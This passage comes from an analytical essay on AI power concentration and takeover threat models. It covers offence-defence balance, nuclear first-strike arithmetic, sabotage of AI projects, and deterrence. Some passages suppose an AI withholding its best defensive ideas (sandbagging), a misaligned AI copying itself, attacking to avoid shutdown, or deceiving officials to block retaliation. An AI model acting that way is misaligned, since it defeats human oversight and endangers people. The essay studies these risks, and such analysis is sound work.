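The leader has 40% of the compute in every row. If the software had 1,000 flaws instead, doubling everyone's compute would help the leader, raising its zero-days from about 38 to 70. We would need to know what fraction of the flaws the defenders can find before we could say whether more compute favours attack.

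The same formula shows how much rivals gain by working together. If the three rivals search separately and then share their results, they find about 50 different flaws between them, after allowing for overlap, which leaves the leader with 20 zero-days. If only the largest rival searches and publishes what it finds, the leader has 28. If the smallest rival has to rely on its own search, the leader has 36 to use against it.

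Even 16 may be far too many, since a single bad flaw can be enough. To bring the expected number below one, the rivals would have to find 98 of the 100 flaws and keep finding flaws faster than programmers or AI added new ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together make growth help attack first and then defence. Full coverage of a point must be enough to protect it. Defenders must be able to cover every point if they invest enough. Until they do, attackers must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if it gets through at even one point, and fail otherwise.

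Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each has a 50% chance of hitting, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That is 25 out of 100 missiles, or 50 out of 200 even with twice as many interceptors. The ship can't pack interceptors densely enough to block every missile, because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate closely and stop several attackers in turn.

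These models are simple, and the real number of flaws or points of attack is unknown, but they show why having more compute than all rivals combined may not be enough. If the leader had 60 units, the rivals had 40 and the system had only 40 flaws, the rivals could repair them all and the leader's majority would be useless in this kind of attack. At low levels of compute, a leader with well under half of the total could get in.

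### Who has gained first from stronger models

In 2019, Garfinkel and Dafoe noted that people still found flaws that automated tools missed. They thought the short-run effect of better tools was unclear, because more searching would help attackers at first, but defenders would benefit if both sides' tools tended to find the same flaws.

In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for AI systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. The average task cost about $152, so defenders could afford to check a great deal of software this way. A month earlier, Google had announced that its AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about and seemed likely to use soon.

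Attackers have benefited too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic was able to detect the campaign and close the attackers' accounts because they were using its service. It couldn't have done this if they had been running an open-weight model on their own chips.

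In April 2026 Anthropic gave defenders a head start by letting large technology companies and organisations that maintain important software look for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release generally. Anthropic said that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, but that maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of them. In this case, defence was now limited by the work of checking each report, writing or approving a repair and persuading users to install it.

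The developer of the strongest model largely decides who benefits first from the flaws the model finds. This helps defenders if the developer wants to protect them, but a leader planning a takeover would keep the flaws to itself. Its rivals would then have to find the same flaws with weaker models, and they wouldn't know how many they had missed.

Biology has similar delays. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous requests. Wittmann and colleagues (2025) reported in *Science* that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that this software often failed to recognise them. Defenders stayed ahead of any known attacker only because the researchers were looking for the weakness and kept it private until they and the companies had a repair ready. The repaired software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

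Expert knowledge from AI models may at first help attackers more than defenders. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) reports that expert virologists averaged 22% on difficult questions about laboratory work in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. A public health laboratory already employs people with this knowledge, so a model helps it less than it would help someone with no training. But answering questions isn't the same as doing the laboratory work, and defenders can use the same model to develop tests and treatments.

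### The optimistic case

In one ending of Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 takes over and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He points out that in the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and air filters in our buildings.

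His example for disease uses three measures. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, telling people immediately that they are infected might cut it to a third of that, and a stronger immune response in the airways might cut what remains by a third. Together they would reduce transmission 18-fold, enough to stop even measles, which spreads from one person to about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. Constant sequencing of environmental samples could also detect a new virus that was spreading quietly, which the usual tests can't do because they detect only known sequences.

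Buterin expects defence to win eventually in computer security. An attacker with the only superhuman tool for finding flaws would find many, but if everyone has such tools, developers can remove the flaws before releasing a program. He admits he is more optimistic than most experts. To resist manipulation, he wants people to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and warns them about deception. This AI could still work if it were somewhat less capable than the AI trying to persuade them. In a short crisis, he thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and programmers to have this protection.

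Buterin's case holds only if the leader doesn't control all the local police and armed forces, can't disable everyone's defences at once by hacking them, and doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves. He also thinks defence is unrealistic if one project gets very far ahead, so he wants AI technology to spread and opposes building a single dominant project, even a well-meaning one. In terms of the defence condition, he is trying to raise both d and f before anyone needs them.

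Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that careful preparation could stop any particular attack, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he thought power would already be too concentrated by then. The American AI companies would have merged, and a rival six months behind during an intelligence explosion would probably lose, perhaps because the stronger AI thought of something the rival hadn't. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier. At least one of them would also need AI that did what its owners wanted, and making sure of this might itself take more than three months.

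Kokotajlo also distinguished surviving an attack from winning a war. France might protect its power grid from hackers, but it would still have to face an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. The researcher Abram Demski argued that if the leader's coalition has all the best AIs, those AIs also design everybody's defences and can make those defences fail.

Davidson was less worried about a six-month lag. He argued that installing physical infrastructure around the world takes years, as does an AI takeover, so a defender six months behind might still be in time. He also thought people could catch an AI that held back its best defensive ideas by asking it for the 50 most promising ones, asking human experts for another 50, and looking for good ideas the AI had left out. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run many impressive projects while neglecting the ones that mattered,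 and that people would never agree on whether this was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion.

The two positions partly assume different situations. Buterin's defences are plausible if several independent projects are close together and have a few years to prepare. They would do little against a project that had already absorbed its rivals. Even in the first situation, the defences might not be ready, because defenders often have the technology and still don't build the defence in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI risk for decades, asked why, if defensive AI keeps pace with dangerous AI, nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage.

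### The pessimistic case

In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that good AI might not be able to stop bad AI even if most AI were good. One reason is that destroying things is often easier than protecting them. Another is that responsible people would want their AI to obey the law, respect property and ask before doing anything drastic, while an AI that had escaped human control would have no such limits.

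Suppose a defensive AI finds copies of a hostile AI on private servers in another country. It could perhaps delete them in seconds, but its owners would have to contact the company that runs the servers, persuade a foreign court or break the law. The hostile AI could keep copying itself in the meantime. So the defenders' 60 units of compute might achieve much less than 60 units used for attack, because the defenders don't have permission to use their best methods.

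Governments can change what defenders are allowed to do. In 2021 a court allowed the FBI to remove malicious software from hundreds of private American computers without asking their owners. Broader permission could let defensive AI act within minutes under rules agreed in advance. But Buterin worries that a powerful AI could take over such a centralised system and use it to attack. He would rather make people and buildings harder to harm, which requires no power over anyone else's computers. Kokotajlo thinks this isn't always possible. For example, giving everyone body armour wouldn't be practical, so we deal with murder mainly by catching murderers.

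*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes another common argument for pessimism, the "many-to-one" problem, in which an attacker has to succeed at only one of the many points defenders must protect. Layers of protection can help. If an attack must pass three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts, one attempt in a thousand succeeds. An attacker who tries 100 times has about a 10% chance of getting through. But if the same AI designed all three layers, one mistake might let an attack through all of them, and adding layers would help much less than this calculation suggests.

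Cheaper defences aren't certain to solve the problem either. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* criticises "naive defensive acceleration", its term for the belief that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology. It predicts some benefit from doing so, but questions whether many of the technologies people call defensive would make catastrophes less likely.

Byrnes's argument applies most strongly to an AI that is willing to wreck the world. A leading project that wants to rule the world can't use the most destructive attacks without damaging what it hopes to gain, so the advantage of attacking may be much smaller.

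### Copying the leader's strategy

Rivals may not need better ideas than the leader if they can copy what it does. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers a world where an unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and people control the other 99%. Following an argument by Jessica Taylor, it divides the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 99% of the total.

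The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has one that would gain them about as much "flexible influence", meaning resources and power they can use however they later choose. The name comes from a proof that the second player in certain board games can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any harmless move and then use the same method.

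If the assumption held in the invented world, the three rivals could copy whatever the leader did with its 40 units and expect to keep 60% of all influence. The leader could expect a majority of the influence only if it held more than half of all resources, which is the combined test.

Christiano lists many ways in which the assumption could fail. The most important for his own work is that aligning AI may be difficult. If rivals must choose between AI they can trust and AI as capable as the leader's, they can't copy how the leader's AI thinks. People are also fragile, so an AI that could survive without air or food could threaten to make the Earth uninhabitable, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. The AI might also be better at manipulating people than they are at manipulating it. And since both sides can lose in a war, whichever side cares less about destruction has an advantage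 in bargaining.

Other failures come from people's choices. Someone who mainly wants a comfortable life will spend resources that an AI with long-term goals would invest. Christiano thought this would give the AI a one-time advantage without changing how the competition works. Wei Dai answered that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the future's value, if people would have cared more about the long term after thinking it over. Christiano added that people might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

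Wei Dai also saw a conflict between keeping AI obedient and keeping it competitive, because an AI that respects its user's wishes also has to respect the user's mistakes. The user may forbid it from copying a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he imagined people telling the AI to make money and make sure they stayed in control of it, and leaving the AI to work out how, rather than giving detailed orders such as "Start a car company". Wei Dai doubted that this fitted Christiano's earlier descriptions of obedient AI, which mostly involved much narrower tasks.

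Wei Dai suggested treating strategy-stealing as a goal rather than an assumption. The rivals in the invented world would then have to keep their models close enough to the leader's to understand what the leader was doing, and keep enough compute free to copy it.

Rivals would also need time to copy what the leader does. If the leader buys chips or builds robot factories over several years, rivals can see it happening and start doing the same. But if a surprise attack has already disabled their data centres, they can respond in kind only if they have some means of striking back that survives it.

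## What rivals need in order to deter a leader

To deter an attack, rivals need a means of striking back that survives the attack and would make the attacker lose more than it gains. They don't need to be able to win the war. Deterrence gives an attacker a strong reason not to attack even though it still can, whereas defence stops an attack or limits its damage, as a software repair or a missile interceptor does.

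A country doesn't have to match an attacker's forces to deter it, as it would to defend against it. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966). For most of history, an army had to defeat the enemy's army before it could do much harm to the enemy's people. With nuclear missiles, a country can destroy its enemy's cities even while losing the war. Schelling called this the "power to hurt" and distinguished it from the strength to take or hold something by force. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so.

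Let V be what a leader would gain by conquering a rival, D what it would lose if the rival retaliated, and p the chance of retaliation as the leader sees it. Attacking isn't worthwhile if

p × D > V.

The rival's share of compute doesn't appear in this condition. In the invented world, the smallest rival has 10 units, so a leader that only wanted its compute would gain at most 10. If retaliation would wreck data centres and cities that the leader values as much as 200 units, a chance of retaliation above 5% is enough to deter it. This holds even if the leader has absorbed the other two rivals and has 90 units, far more than the combined test requires. But if this rival were the only one left to remove before the leader ruled the world, the leader might value success at 100 units, and the chance of retaliation would then have to be above 50%.

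Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed AI and nuclear deterrence with 80,000 Hours in 2026. Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the combined economies of the United States and South Korea are a thousand times the size of North Korea's. Neither advantage lets the stronger side dictate terms on the issues that matter most to the weaker one. Like Schelling and the political scientist Robert Jervis, Winter-Levy thinks disputes between nuclear powers depend less on strength than on who is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually risk more than one trying to gain something.

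However, a small rival's deterrent mainly protects that rival. Its threat to start a nuclear war to defend others is harder to believe, since it would probably lose its own cities. A leader could therefore conquer everyone else and leave the armed rival alone. In the invented example, the leader would then control 90% of the compute, though it would not rule the world.

### The arithmetic of a first strike

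Nuclear retaliation requires a second-strike capability, the ability to strike back after absorbing an attack. Lalwani described three ways to take this ability away. An attacker could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications its leaders use to order a launch, or shoot down whatever it launches.

If the rival has 600 warheads and the attacker destroys each one independently with 99% probability, six survive on average, and the chance that none survives is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%. At 99.9% probability, the average falls to 0.6 and the chance that none survives rises to about 55%, which still leaves the attacker with about a 45% chance of failure. To have a 99% chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would need to reduce its chance of missing each warhead to about 1 in 60,000.

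China had about 600 warheads in January 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and was adding about 100 a year. The table shows the same calculation for other countries, using SIPRI's estimates of their military stockpiles at that date.

| Country | Warheads | Average survivors at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99% | Chance that none survives at 99.9% |
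|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 43 | almost 0 | 1% |
| China | 600 | 6 | 0.2% | 55% |
| France | 290 | 3 | 5% | 75% |
| Britain | 225 | 2 | 10% | 80% |
| North Korea | 50 | 0.5 | 61% | 95% |

SIPRI also listed 3,700 warheads for the United States, 180 for India, 170 for Pakistan and 90 for Israel. An American project trying to rule the world would have to deal with about 5,900 warheads in eight other countries. It would probably have to attack them all at once, because an attack on one country would alert the others. Even with a 99.9% chance of destroying each warhead, its chance of destroying every one would be about 0.3%. Such a leader would have to overcome its rivals' combined arsenals, whether or not the rivals were allies.

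It is a strong assumption that each warhead's survival is independent, because warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, and one submarine can carry as many as 200, according to Winter-Levy. If the 600 warheads sat on 60 launchers with ten each, and the attacker destroyed each launcher with 99% probability, six warheads would still survive on average. But the chance that none survived would be about 55% instead of 0.2%. Britain keeps all its warheads for four submarines, so an attacker that could destroy each submarine with 99% probability would have a 96% chance of disarming Britain.

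Shared errors can also help the defender. If there is a 10% chance that the attacker's whole map of hiding places is wrong, the attacker's chance of complete success can't exceed 90%, however accurate its missiles are.

Experts also disagree about whether destroying nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would be worth anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost pointless because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. The American government has long favored damage limitation, the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader that expected to rule the world afterwards might accept losses that no elected government would.

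A leader's share of compute doesn't measure how close it is to removing its rivals' ability to launch a second strike, because that requires a certain absolute level of capability. A project with 90% of the world's compute might be unable to find submarines, while one with 30% might manage it after a breakthrough in sensors. If every project's compute grew tenfold, their shares would stay the same, but each might be closer to finding submarines.

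### Whether AI could find every weapon

Submarines are probably the hardest weapons to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater. Low-frequency sound travels far, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that scan the surface for wakes. But the searcher would also need enormous numbers of underwater drones and sensors, some of them in waters the defender patrols. The defender could confuse the sensors by playing recordings of submarines underwater.

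The United States became good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and 1980s. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. But Winter-Levy said the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal. He cited work by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years.

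AI seems better suited to finding the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and military parades provide plenty of pictures for training a model. A good model could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to bomb. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads, building decoys and driving the trucks faster, and none of these requires AI as good as the leader's.

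Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case Britain is destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy is least certain about hacking, which might at least delay a response while the attacker looks for the remaining weapons. But the attacker could not rehearse on the real networks, because the rehearsal might look like the start of a war.

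Others think a large lead in AI could overcome these problems. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that countries with weaker AI would struggle to build countermeasures quickly enough. It also stresses how much an attacker must do at once, including stopping a rival from launching as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly concludes that nuclear weapons protect countries without comparable AI only temporarily.

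Today's leading developers are only months apart, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that such a small lead would be enough to dominate rivals. They suggest that AI at level 30 on an imaginary scale might dominate AI at level 15 but not AI at level 29. Rivals could keep the gap small by stealing models. An intelligence explosion could widen it, but would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a leader that lost control would have no advantage to use.

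AI could also help the side that is hiding its missiles. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* recounts the RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI may work as a "fog of war machine", producing better deceptions instead of a clear view of the battlefield. An attacker would then need to find the real missiles among decoys that an AI had designed to fool the attacker's own AI.

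The dispute depends largely on whether leaders gain new abilities faster than rivals can respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think that second-strike capabilities will probably survive gradual AI progress but are much less sure about a very fast takeoff. Rivals would have years of warning if a country filled the oceans with sensors, but none if it only got better at analysing its existing satellite images, so they might not know they had lost their deterrent. Even then, the country's government would have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on its advice.

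Deterrence could also fail even if no one has this ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a government that merely believes its weapons are vulnerable has a reason to prepare to launch them on short notice. Fast autonomous weapons and faster military decisions would leave less time to notice a false alarm.

### Interceptors in space

An attacker doesn't need a perfect first strike if it can shoot down the surviving missiles. If it destroys each of 600 warheads with 99% probability and stops 90% of those that remain, the chance that none gets through is about 55%, the same as for a 99.9% first strike without missile defense.

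Stopping 90% would be very hard. Missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China arrive in less than 30 minutes and can come from unexpected directions, and decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Russia is also developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which missile defences couldn't stop, and any country could try smuggling bombs into ports.

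Golden Dome, the planned American missile defense system, includes interceptors in orbit. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, compares them to Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan from the late 1980s. An interceptor in low orbit is near any particular launch site for only a few minutes at a time, so most of the fleet is out of range at any moment. If one interceptor in a thousand were within reach, to use an illustrative figure, the leader would need 10,000 to meet ten missiles launched together and 300,000 to meet 300. For each missile a rival added at the same site, the leader would have to add a thousand interceptors.

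Cheap launches make this ratio less discouraging for the leader. SpaceX already launches nearly 80% of all payload sent to space, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026). In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, Parrack and Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space.

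A leader with a 99% share would outmatch all its rivals combined by 99 to 1, but it would overcome their nuclear deterrents only if its interceptors worked against hundreds of missiles and their decoys. Rivals could also jam or hack the interceptors, attack them with ground-based lasers or strike the launch sites. China has already invested in anti-satellite weapons and in a system for bombing targets from orbit. FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025) describes the bombing system as a way around future defences in space.

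Lamb and Grego (2026) reject Golden Dome outright in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*. Others expect a more limited defense that would not remove Russia's or China's deterrent. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) says its purpose is to stop attacks on US leadership and attacks by rogue states. A workshop summary from the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2025) says that Golden Dome can't protect the country completely and that there is still no political basis for trying to negate the Russian and Chinese deterrents.

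These judgements apply to a system that people would build with roughly today's industry. Robot factories that doubled their output every few months could make 300,000 interceptors affordable. Parrack expects the United States to develop the ability to break deterrence from space but refrain from using it. Its rivals would then depend on American restraint, and they could watch the interceptors being launched for months or years beforehand.

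### Attacking before the lead is complete

Katzke and Futerman argue that a race for superintelligence is dangerous because a rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to act while it still has one. The more convincing the claim that superintelligence would bring military dominance, the more reason other countries have to attack the project before it succeeds. They might risk a limited attack on data centres and chip plants, hoping that neither side would let it become a nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this danger: its rivals fail to understand what is at stake, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they might win the race themselves.

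In the early 1960s the United States seriously discussed crippling China's nuclear programme, but it didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. So a strong motive doesn't guarantee a preventive attack, even when the target is much weaker.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want the danger of attack to create stability. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, in which each country expects its rivals to sabotage any project that seems likely to give it control over the others. Rivals would begin by spying on the project, and could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often, so that the resulting model was disappointing and nobody could easily say why. If this didn't work, they could openly attack cooling systems or power plants with computer viruses, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets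 unrelated to AI.

A saboteur needs far less compute than its target. If an attack disabled half of the hypothetical leader's chips, the leader would have 20 units left against its rivals' combined 60. It would then need an algorithmic lead of about 7.4 months, instead of 2.7, to outmatch them in effective compute. Any rival, even the smallest, could do this damage. If each had an independent 50% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. But the leader would retaliate against whichever rival attacked, so each would prefer that another do it.

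Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a leader could protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage it during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

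Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see several weaknesses in the plan. Better algorithms and better methods for training across many sites will eventually make large data centres unnecessary for dangerous AI, so sabotage might slow development but couldn't stop it permanently. AI could also fix software flaws and catch spies until bombing was the only form of sabotage left. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed a dangerous model was training there. Even in wars between countries that are good at hacking, few cyberattacks have done severe damage.

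They also doubt that everyone would understand the rules. MAIM deters only leaders who believe their rivals would sabotage them. AI also keeps changing, so a threshold that makes sense one year may not the next. A long standoff might also encourage countries to train AIs to gain power over their enemies, which could make the AIs more dangerous to everyone.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated some of this. They want governments to state in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities, and let inspectors, possibly AIs, distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that it could buy time for safety research, and they acknowledge that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war. They can't say whether the standoff or the race is more dangerous, and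 they prefer international agreements with inspections and penalties.

Hiding a whole project would be harder than hiding its training. A training run of 10^26 operations needs under 1% of the world's chips for a month, which a country might be able to conceal. But a leader that relied on its compute to overpower everyone would also have to run huge numbers of AI workers, and it could hardly conceal 40% of the world's chips. The threat of sabotage is therefore more effective against a leader that depends on a large AI workforce than against one that needs only a single model and a good idea.

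The leader might also stop because it feared its own AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that each choose whether to race or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In a simple case, a country would win for certain by racing and get nothing by pausing. If winning safely is worth 1 and catastrophe costs C, racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, which is negative if C is above about 5.7. So a government that considered losing control six times as bad as winning was good would stop without any threat from its rivals.

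When the countries in the model are nearly level, each is more likely to race because it fears the other. A country far behind may also keep racing after the leader has paused, if it sees a chance to overtake and doesn't think a catastrophe would be bad enough to justify pausing. In other cases, both countries would rather pause together than race together, but neither will pause unless it trusts the other to do the same. Inspections would help in these cases, but threats of sabotage might reduce that trust.

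### Withholding chipmaking tools

A supplier can threaten a leader without weapons or AI of its own. If ASML and the Dutch government made further deliveries of chipmaking machines depend on the leader's behaviour, the leader would have to weigh its plans against losing future chips.

The invented leader might expect to add 40 units of compute over the next year while its rivals added 60. If a cut-off reduced only the leader's additions to a third, it would end the year with about 53 units and its rivals with 120, so its share would fall from 40% to 31%. But if the cut-off reduced everyone's additions to a third, the leader would still have 40%, just as a country in Davidson's example kept its majority when an end to trade cut every country's output to a third.

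ASML would find it hard to hurt only an American leader, because most American AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which also supply other countries. To single out the American leader, TSMC would have to refuse its orders or the Taiwanese government would have to block them, but Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence. ASML's most advanced machines also contain light sources made in California, so the American government could stop ASML from building more of these machines.

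The faster the leader's economy can grow, the sooner it would recover from a cut-off. If output fell to a third of its previous level, it would have to double about 1.6 times to recover. That takes about 48 years if output doubles every 30 years, as it has in recent history, but 19 months if it doubles every year and seven weeks if it doubles every month. Recovery might take longer, since the leader would first have to learn how to make what it used to buy. Even so, the threat of a cut-off is strongest before AI starts to speed up industry.

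A supplier also loses most of its influence once it cuts off the leader. The leader's existing chips keep working, and it then has a strong reason to develop its own tools and nothing more to lose by ignoring the supplier. A credible promise to keep supplying a leader that behaves well is therefore as important as the threat to stop.

### When threats don't work

A leader that outgrows its rivals peacefully may never do anything that would justify nuclear war. If its share of world output rose from 40% to 41%, nobody would believe a rival's threat to destroy its cities over the extra percentage point, because carrying out the threat would invite the rival's own destruction. The threat would be no easier to believe at 42% or 43%. Schelling compared this kind of gradual advance to a child who, told not to go into the water, sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, and then wades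 a little deeper.

Rivals can make their threats more believable by tying them to an event that is easy to recognise, such as an attack on their submarines or the launch of the ten-thousandth interceptor. A threat to retaliate for being locked out of space would be harder to make believable, because the lockout might take away most of a country's future without killing anyone. Even after falling far behind, a country with a second-strike capability could probably keep its territory and government, as North Korea has. That would change if the leader used its new wealth to find the country's missiles or shoot them down.

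A leader may also wrongly believe that its rivals can't retaliate. If its AI reports that it can destroy each of its rivals' 600 warheads with 99.9% probability when the true figure is 99%, the leader thinks it has a 55% chance of escaping retaliation, but its real chance is 0.2%. Its rivals might know the estimate is wrong but be unable to prove it without revealing where their missiles are.

The leader might also doubt that survivors would retaliate, since destroying the leader's cities wouldn't bring anyone back. Britain's letters of last resort to its submarine commanders and Russia's Perimeter launch system are meant to make retaliation believable even after a country's government has been killed. But automatic retaliation can start a war by accident, particularly if someone can feed the system false signals.

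Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind can't deter each other with nuclear weapons. A foreign government could threaten the leading company's home country, but the company might care less about that country's cities than its home government does. If the company had secretly taken control of that government, a foreign rival might not realise until there was no one left who could be persuaded to stop the company.

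A misaligned AI may not value what people threaten. Threatening to destroy cities wouldn't deter an AI that cared nothing for the people in them. But it might still need power stations, chip plants and the workers who run them. A nuclear war would destroy many of these, so the AI would have a reason to avoid war until robots could maintain everything it needed. After that, people would have to threaten its chips, its factories or something else that mattered to its goals, and they might not know what those goals were.

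An AI could also keep copies of itself in many places, so threatening to destroy one data centre might do little to deter it. If it expected people to shut it down or retrain it anyway, it would have little to lose by attacking. To deter such an AI, people would have to offer it something worth keeping as well as threaten it, and it would have to believe both the offer and the threat. It might also prevent retaliation by deceiving the officials who would have to order it, without needing to find any submarines.

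How much capability a leader needs depends on its aim. The table compares four aims, from least to most demanding.

| The leader's aim | The bar it must clear | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | Have defences that hold, or a second strike that no attacker can be confident of removing. It doesn't need to be larger than anyone. | An attacker that can disarm it or doesn't fear retaliation |
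| Coerce one rival | Make refusal cost that rival more than giving in. If the demand threatens the rival's survival, the leader must also be able to remove its second strike. | A rival with a second strike and more to lose than the leader has to gain |
| Stop other AI projects | Find every dangerous project and disable it or cut off its chips, as often as necessary, at a cost the leader can bear. | Hidden projects, independent chip production or a believable threat of retaliation |
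| Rule the world | Withstand sabotage while preparing, remove every rival's second strike at about the same time, and then keep control of territory and industry. | One surviving deterrent that the leader believes in and fears |
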